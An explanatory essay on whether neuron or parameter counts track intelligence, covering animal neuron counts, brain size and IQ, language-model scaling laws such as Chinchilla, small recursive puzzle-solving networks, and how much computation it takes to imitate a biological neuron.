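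But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only 5.6 billion. Mammals usually have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, but the elephant has almost 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons process touch and movement in the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which receive only about four or five inputs each. The usual conversion of 1,000 synapses per neuron is therefore far too high for most of the neurons in an elephant's or a human's brain.

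Birds and mammals also distribute their neurons differently across the brain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares neuron counts in the cerebellum and the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds have about 1, and mammals have 0.26 in the cortex. A parrot with the same total number of neurons as a typical mammal would have more than twice as many in its pallium as the mammal has in its cortex.

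### Neurons in the cortex or pallium

After the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues narrowed their hypothesis to neurons in the cortex. This version fits elephants well. They have more cortical neurons than macaques and fewer than great apes, and they share some abilities with great apes, including cooperation and recognizing themselves in a mirror. But because the hypothesis had been revised to fit one animal, it needed to be tested on others, and whales provided a test.

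In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large species of dolphin, has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex. This is almost twice the human number by the same method, and they concluded that the human count does not explain human ability. They studied ten whales using stereology, which involves counting cells in thin slices of tissue and multiplying their density by the volume of the whole region. They counted an average of 198 neocortical neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented about 190 million.

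Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that such small samples had produced far too high a figure. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, so the group used its neuron counts from five hoofed species, made for *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, to predict the pilot whale's count. The prediction was only about 3 billion cortical neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues compared the two methods on a species for which an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion. They divided the cortex of one half-brain into 148 blocks, ground up each block and counted its neurons, and obtained 3.2 billion for the whole cortex.

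The lower figure is more credible, because the team processed the entire half-brain and the result matches the prediction based on hoofed mammals. But it comes from a single whale, and from the group whose hypothesis the high figures challenged. Until someone recounts a pilot whale's cortical neurons in the same way, the estimates for that species range from about 3 billion, level with a baboon, to 37 billion, more than any person has.

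Human counts also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. In each study, the highest individual count was at least about twice the lowest. Some of that spread is measurement error, but a comparison between species based on one or two brains can easily be off by a similar factor.

Birds provide the strongest support for counting neurons instead of weighing brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in 28 bird species. Songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. Chappell attributes this to flight, which favors light brains and therefore small, tightly packed neurons. In the table, the bird counts come from Olkowicz's team, and the chimpanzee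 counts are extrapolated from other primates.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 370 g | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
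| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The last column comes closest to a plausible ranking, with people first, great apes next and the macaw level with a monkey whose brain weighs four times as much. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports supporting evidence from outside the laboratory. In a recent survey, bird species with more pallial neurons more often invented new behavior, such as trying an unfamiliar food.

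Even so, neuron counts explain only part of the ravens' success on the cylinder task. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's but has only six to seven times as many neurons in the relevant region. That is still a large difference, yet the two species had the same score.

Parrots have as many pallial neurons as crows, or more, and solve difficult problems in other experiments. But *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that all four parrot species tested did much worse on the cylinder task than ravens, crows and jackdaws. Either having many pallial neurons doesn't guarantee motor self-regulation, or the task doesn't measure it well. If the task is at fault, the ravens' perfect score is weaker evidence too.

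### What a bee can do with a million neurons

Honeybees have about a million neurons and no cortex, yet they navigate, communicate with other bees, build and organize themselves socially. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) cite these abilities, among others, in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology and SETI?* and conclude that "programming seems to be no less important than brain capacity."

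Most of those behaviors are largely innate, so experiments on learning are better evidence. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly past a colored sign into a maze and choose the arm marked with the same color. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns they had never been trained on, so they had apparently learned a rule about sameness, not just which color led to sugar. In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues rewarded bees for choosing the smaller of two numbers of shapes. The bees later treated a blank card as smaller than one.

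Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in a 2009 review, *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, that much of the extra tissue in large brains repeats circuits that small brains already have. For example, an eye with more light-sensitive cells sees finer detail, but the brain needs more neurons to repeat the same processing at more points in the image. On this view, extra neurons often bring sharper senses, more precise movement or a larger memory, and only sometimes a new kind of ability.

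The bee results can't show that size is unimportant, because some tasks that look advanced need only a very small network. Vera Vasas and Chittka showed in 2019 that a simulated network of four artificial units can estimate the number of items in a display if it scans them one at a time, as bees do. Bees are good evidence that a few impressive abilities don't require a large brain, but nobody has shown that bees have anything like an ape's range of abilities.

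### Brain size among people

People also differ in brain size, and they can all take the same test. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in scores that brain volume accounts for, which is about 6 percent. Gideon Nave and colleagues later used brain scans of more than 13,000 people from a single British database and found a correlation of 0.19, or about 4 percent of the variance.

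On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average. Brain size is almost useless for predicting an individual's score, since knowing it reduces the typical error of a guess only from 15 points to 14.6. Men have larger brains than women on average, but there is no consistent difference in IQ. Deaner took this as a sign that body size does matter to some extent.

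A weak correlation within one species doesn't rule out a strong one between species. Healthy adult brains differ much less in size than a monkey's brain does from an ape's, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. But the weak correlation does mean that other differences between brains easily outweigh a moderate difference in size, even when the brains have the same basic design.

### Why the pattern weakens across groups

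Related species resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Four of the six best performers in MacLean's cylinder task were great apes. If brain size had nothing to do with the task and any large-brained lineage had an even chance of doing well, four unrelated lineages would all do well one time in 16. But if the four apes inherited both the large brain and the ability from one common ancestor, all four would do well one time in two.

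Biologists correct for shared ancestry with statistical methods that use the family tree to give less weight to agreement between close relatives. When MacLean's team did this for the A-not-B task, brain size predicted scores among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals. The team tested few other mammals, and a single trial per animal is a crude measure, so they could have missed a weaker relation. Still, because 23 of the 36 species were primates, a correlation across the whole sample mostly describes primates.

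Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis reviewed the field in *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number* (2023). They accept that brain size and neuron number both correlate with particular abilities, but they describe the correlations as very noisy and find that they weaken as a study includes more kinds of animals. If neuron number were the main cause of intelligence in all animals, studying a wider range of brains should make the relation easier to see. Barron and Mourmourakis think the explanation is how neurons connect. Adding a layer to a network, adding a parallel pathway and enlarging an existing one all add neurons, but they affect what the network can do in different ways.

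Neuron counts predict intelligence best within one group of animals, such as primates, whose brains share a plan and differ mainly in scale. They have the least support in comparisons between distantly related groups, which is a problem for network-size charts with animals on the vertical axis. The mid-2010s chart places the bee, the frog and the octopus near each other, although they belong to groups that separated more than 500 million years ago. Among machines, the nearest equivalent to a single animal group would be a series of networks with the same design and training but different sizes.

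Even a correct ranking would not show how much ability a given number of neurons adds. People have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Much of what people can do that chimpanzees cannot depends on language and on knowledge passed down over generations. By 50,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, wrote or did algebra, human brains were already as large as they are today.

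## Do larger artificial networks perform better?

Brain comparisons work best among animals whose brains are organized in the same way. Machine-learning researchers can make a similar comparison by training networks of the same design on the same text, varying the number of parameters, and measuring how well each network predicts text it hasn't seen. Larger networks perform better in these experiments, and the relationship between size and performance is far more regular than it is for brains.

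### The case for size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. Their networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and most were transformers, the design behind today's language models. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. If the probability is always one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it is always one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

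With plenty of training data, the loss followed a power law, *L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters. Each doubling of *N* cut the loss by about 5 percent, and each tenfold increase cut it by about 16 percent. The trend showed no sign of slowing in the largest models, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten eventually.

The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a network with 48 narrower layers and roughly the same number of parameters. Larger networks also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. When the researchers tested the models on books and Wikipedia instead of the web pages used for training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell with size in the same way.

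This is much better evidence than any correlation between species, because the researchers chose the sizes and kept the rest of the training the same. OpenAI later built GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest network in the study.

### A formula for size and data

A formula with only *N* in it assumes that data never run short. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula that includes both size and data:

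*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word follows "She opened the". The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as parameters and training tokens increase.

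The original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. It traced the error to Hoffmann's fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best values, and to rounding in Hoffmann's paper, which gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. The rounding alone shifts the data penalty by about 13 percent.

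| Constant | 2022 fit | Corrected 2024 fit | Standard error of the 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Both sets of constants are now out of date, since they describe one network design, one collection of text and the training methods of 2022. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit such laws while holding the architecture and data constant, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The corrected formula is still useful for showing the effect of size alone.

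Since 10<sup>0.3478</sup> is about 2.2, a tenfold rise in *N* cuts the size penalty to 45 percent of its previous value and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The table applies the corrected constants to models trained on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3 and most of the large models that followed it. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability the model gives to the right token.

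| Parameters | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.132 | 2.306 | 1 in 10.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.132 | 2.110 | 1 in 8.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.132 | 2.021 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.132 | 1.982 | 1 in 7.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 | 1 in 7.0 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 8.5 percent and the third by only 2 percent. At 100 billion parameters, limited data adds more to the loss than limited size does, and adding parameters cannot remove the part due to limited data.

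### Chinchilla and Gopher

Training a transformer with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a model with twice as many parameters can be trained on only half as many tokens. The best split is where 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens. In the loss formula, this is where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty.

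Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021, was far from that balance. It had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula gives it a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, so an extra percent of data would have reduced the loss almost three times as much as an extra percent of parameters. Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, therefore trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Its size penalty is 0.082 and its data penalty is 0.075, so it is close to balanced. The formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher.

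Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 percent. It scored higher in 51 subjects, the same in two and lower in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4 percent and scored lower on only four.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a different version of the training algorithm and divided text into tokens slightly differently, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable models at full scale. They also warned that the more text a model is trained on, the more likely that text is to include some of the test material. But they had predicted the result from hundreds of smaller models before training Chinchilla, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

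For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the later advice and reviews attempts to explain the disagreement. One attributes much of it to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave the embedding table out of the parameter count, so this counting convention may have helped lead researchers to build models that were too large.

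A network-size chart places Gopher four times as high as Chinchilla, although Chinchilla is the better model. Such charts put the human level at 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the human brain by a round estimate. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a network of that size would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used.

### From loss to abilities

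Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10 percent to 90 percent, it has learned to add, but its loss has fallen by only 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

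Scoring can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a problem takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 1 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 12 percent, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called skills that are absent in small models but present in large ones "emergent abilities". Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the apparent suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. On either view, knowing a future model's loss isn't enough to predict which abilities it will have.

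Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, met this problem when they tried to predict test scores from size. The small models they had trained mostly scored no better than random guessing, so their results could not show where scores would start to rise. The researchers had to add larger, finished models from other developers, which already had the ability being tested, and fit a second formula, an S-shaped curve from loss to score. They also measured the loss on worked answers to the test questions instead of on general text.

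Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, so a model that is clearly better at predicting text can still be worse at a particular kind of reasoning.

### Size and general ability in 591 models

Controlled experiments vary only size and data, but the models people release differ in many other ways. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined how well size predicts ability among released models. They used scores from March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they had results for 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge.

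People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. The tendency is even stronger in language models. Among models, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. The figures for people are 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50 percent. The models' tests are longer than human tests and include no spatial tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports the charts in one respect, because a single number can summarize much of what these models can do.

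The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac estimated that parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variance (squaring 0.54 gives 29 percent). This correlation is much stronger than the 0.24 between brain volume and test scores in people, but the largest models had hundreds of times as many parameters as the smallest, and healthy human brains vary far less in size.

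The relation was also curved. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Only ten models were larger, too few to show how ability changes beyond that size. The curve resembles the shrinking gains in the scaling formula, but the researchers had no figures for training data, so they couldn't check whether a lack of data caused it.

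That gap matters for interpreting the correlation. If every developer used exactly 20 tokens per parameter, size and data would rise in step, and no statistical method could separate their effects on scores. Release date can bias the result in either direction. If newer models are both larger and trained with better methods, the benefit of those methods will be attributed to size. If developers use the better methods in small models, size will look less useful than it is.

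Shared ancestry is a problem here, as it is with the great apes. Developers make many of the models on Hugging Face by adjusting or merging a few originals. The median size in the sample, 7.24 billion parameters, is that of Mistral 7B, one of the most widely adapted models of the time. Ilić and Gignac looked for near-duplicates partly by comparing names, which misses models that have the same parent but different names.

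The evidence that size improves a network therefore comes from the controlled experiments. The correlation shows how well size predicts general ability among real models, where size left roughly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Factual knowledge follows size more closely. Li found that the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 percent of the variation in factual recall among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores on Ilić and Gignac's separate factor for knowledge and reading hardly rose beyond 20 billion parameters. But their tests cover school and college subjects, while many of Li's questions are about facts so obscure that only very large models have stored them.

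### More ability per parameter

Developers have also learned to get better performance from a network of a given size. Xiao and colleagues measured this with what they call capability density. They trained six small reference models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, and used them to estimate how large a model of that type would need to be to reach a given test score. A model's density is the estimated size for its score divided by its actual size. For example, if a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would, its density is 3.

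Across 29 open-weight models released from 2023 on, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend the researchers named the densing law. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched it with about 35 percent of the parameters. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still cites the 3.3-month figure.

This rate is uncertain. All the reference models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the estimated sizes for stronger models are extrapolations. Training data that resemble the test questions can also raise a model's density without making it more capable in general. The trend covers less than two years. Li illustrates the law with a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, or one doubling every 11 months. Doubling every 3.3 months would have produced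 a gain of almost 2,000 times over the same period.

Longer training explains some of the rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, almost the same as the 2.01 predicted for GPT-3, which is 22 times as large. But even with unlimited data, the smaller model's loss would never fall below 1.99, so it could not match Chinchilla.

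The gains don't extend to storing facts. When Li compared older and newer models of the same size, factual recall had improved at only a tenth of the rate the densing law predicts, an improvement too small to distinguish from zero.

The number of parameters needed to reach a given level of reasoning keeps falling. A network-size chart that draws human ability as a horizontal line leaves this out. If that line represented a level of reasoning, it would have to slope downward.

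### Small networks that solve puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the most extreme case, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. Its best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

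| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The model makes up for its small size by reusing the same two layers. It starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, and then revises the draft. Three of these rounds make up one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. A signal therefore passes through as many as 672 layers (2 layers × 7 updates × 3 rounds × 16 steps), although the network stores the weights of only two.

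Making the network larger lowered its accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 87.4 percent of them with two layers but only 79.5 percent with four, using about the same amount of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, since the model learned from only 1,000 original puzzles and shuffled versions of them. This agrees with the scaling experiments, in which extra parameters help only if there is enough data.

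*Less is More* won first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), but its model is very narrow. Each kind of puzzle needs its own training, and the version that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues examined a publicly released copy of the model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). The network receives each puzzle together with a learned code that identifies it. When the researchers replaced the codes with a blank or random one, the score fell from 40 percent to zero, though the grids were unchanged. They question how easily the model could handle a new puzzle that has no code.

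Later versions are stronger. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a network with 13.6 million parameters that solves 59.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within two attempts and 98.4 percent of the Sudoku puzzles. But *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) notes that the evidence for the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy comes from puzzles with exactly one correct answer. DeepSeek R1 scores lower than the Tiny Recursive Model on these puzzles, but it can also write programs and translate, and it wasn't trained specifically for ARC-AGI. Like the honeybee experiments, the tiny networks show that an impressive skill doesn't require a large network, but they are weak evidence about how many parameters a broad range of skills requires.

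### Gains from practice and longer reasoning

Language models can also improve a great deal with no change in size. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using this method on a model with 671 billion parameters. The model's score on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, an improvement that a chart of network size would not show.

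Size still mattered. When DeepSeek used the same method on a network with 32 billion parameters, the network scored only 47.0 percent. It scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate solutions written by the company's larger reasoning model. The smaller network was therefore large enough to learn the skill, but the first method did not produce it. The two networks also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

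Ordinary additional training can also improve performance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's coding and cyber defense scores.

The other way to improve is to use more computation on each question. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can answer many times and take a vote. If it gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually win. Voting can't help if the model never finds the right answer. Voting among 64 answers raised the DeepSeek model's exam score from 71.0 to 86.7 percent. The Tiny Recursive Model also relies on voting. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it solved 29.25 percent of the puzzles in a single attempt and 40 percent when it voted over 1,000 altered versions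 of each puzzle.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared adding parameters with giving a model more computation at the time of use. On problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, the extra computation let it outperform a model 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, a larger model was the better use of computation. A parameter count doesn't measure how much computation a model uses to answer a question.

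### The largest models in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Mistral Large 4, whose weights became public in late October, has 1 trillion. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI last published a flagship model's size in 2020, for GPT-3, and Google last did so in 2022, for PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), on September 1, 2026, the top four models in a widely used ranking were closed and the next four were open. Network-size charts therefore have no reliable data points for the systems that come closest to human ability.

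Outsiders can only estimate the size of closed models. Li estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it gets right. The estimates put several closed models plausibly above 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model in the study, but they can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

Published model sizes have grown little since 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues list Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from that year, at 1.7 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, released more than five years later, is about 1.6 times as large. In Epoch AI's data for the years up to 2021, sizes doubled every four to eight months. If they had kept doubling even at the slower rate, the largest published language models would have grown about 300-fold. Some leading open models now use fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large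 4 each use 49 billion, less than a tenth as many as the largest conventional language model of 2021. In the same period, language models went from writing fluent but unreliable text to solving open problems in mathematics.

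## Is an artificial neuron equivalent to a biological one?

Some network-size charts count each artificial unit as a neuron. This would be fair if the two were functionally equivalent, meaning that they produced the same outputs from the same inputs, but they are nowhere near equivalent in this sense. However, a biological neuron can be far more complicated than an artificial unit without being far more useful, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the difference.

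### What the artificial unit leaves out

One equation describes an artificial unit completely:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant that training also sets, and *f* is the simple function applied to the sum. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) traces the design to what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s.

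Time doesn't appear in this equation. A biological neuron receives spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, and their effect depends on when they arrive. The simplest model that includes timing is the integrate-and-fire neuron. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the neuron's voltage, the effect fades, and the neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) uses a version of this model as a test case. In that version, an excitatory spike adds 5 millivolts, and 37 percent of that remains after 20 milliseconds. Two spikes that arrive together add 10 millivolts. If the second arrives 20 milliseconds after the first, the total reaches only 6.8 millivolts, and the neuron may not fire.

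Real cortical neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive thousands of inputs along branching fibers called dendrites. Many of their synapses have NMDA receptors, which pass current only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbors are also active. When enough neighbors are active within tens of milliseconds, the branch can produce a local spike.

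*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or. Three threshold units in two layers can compute this, but a single unit can't, because if each input alone exceeds a positive threshold, their sum does too. The same review reports that a modeled human pyramidal neuron can produce about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. A chart of neuron counts would therefore treat unequal cells as equal even if it included only animals.

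Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine also change how a neuron responds to the same input. Eve Marder and other neuroscientists studied this in crabs and lobsters, in which a circuit of about 30 neurons controls stomach movements. Different chemicals make the same neurons, with the same wiring, produce different rhythms.

Synapses change over several timescales. A burst of spikes can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a few seconds, while repeated activity can change it for hours or longer. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that synapses between cultured rat neurons grew lastingly stronger if the input arrived within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fired, and weaker if it arrived just after. Over days, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. The parameters of most language models, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends.

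### Imitating one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of it. The simulated cell was a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in its membrane. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the output. Each network received the input spikes up to a given millisecond and had to predict the voltage in the cell body and whether the neuron would fire in that millisecond.

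The table shows which networks succeeded. The score is the chance that a network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal, without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
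| Pyramidal, complete | Seven layers of 128 channels each | 0.991 |

For the complete neuron, the researchers tried many ordinary networks without success. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the record of past inputs. In the journal version of the study, published in *Neuron* in 2021, the network needed five to eight layers.

With the NMDA receptors removed, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the depth came from one type of receptor. A network with four hidden units could also imitate a model of a single dendritic branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors. One of the four units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch inward.

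Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* presents the result as a sign of how far behind AI is. If each biological neuron counts as seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 artificial units, the brain's 86 billion neurons would count as 77 trillion units, about a million times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. But Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their measure is only an upper bound, because they had searched only two kinds of network and a much smaller one might do the same job.

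*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model. It needs only about 20 memory values, each of which fades at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network updates these values by combining them with the new inputs, so the model doesn't have to work out the recent past again from the record of earlier inputs.

An even smaller version of the model first added up the inputs from neighboring synapses on the same branch, as dendrites do, and then combined the branches. It needed about 8,100 parameters, and a variant with 5,329 still passed the accuracy threshold.

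| Network that imitates the neuron | Parameters | Parameters for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | About 10 million | 8.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Standard network with memory (LSTM) | 266,000 | 2.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Leaky-memory model | 53,000 | 4.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Leaky-memory model with branches | 8,104 | 7.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

All four rows describe the same neuron, yet the apparent size of the brain falls by a factor of about 1,200 from the first row to the last. On a chart where network size doubles every 2.4 years, that difference would move the crossing point almost 25 years earlier. Even the lowest total is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, and most of the brain's neurons are the much simpler granule cells of the cerebellum.

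### What the cost of imitation measures

An imitation of a neuron has to reproduce every detail that affects the neuron's output, whether or not the rest of the brain uses it. Spieler and colleagues note that neurons don't themselves imitate other neurons. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor. A full physical model of a transistor is enormously complicated, but only a tiny part of that complexity contributes to what a computer does.

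The same test gives an absurd result in the other direction. A person needs minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers with pencil and paper, while a cheap processor does millions of such multiplications per second. If the work needed to imitate a system measured its intelligence, the processor would rank far above the person.

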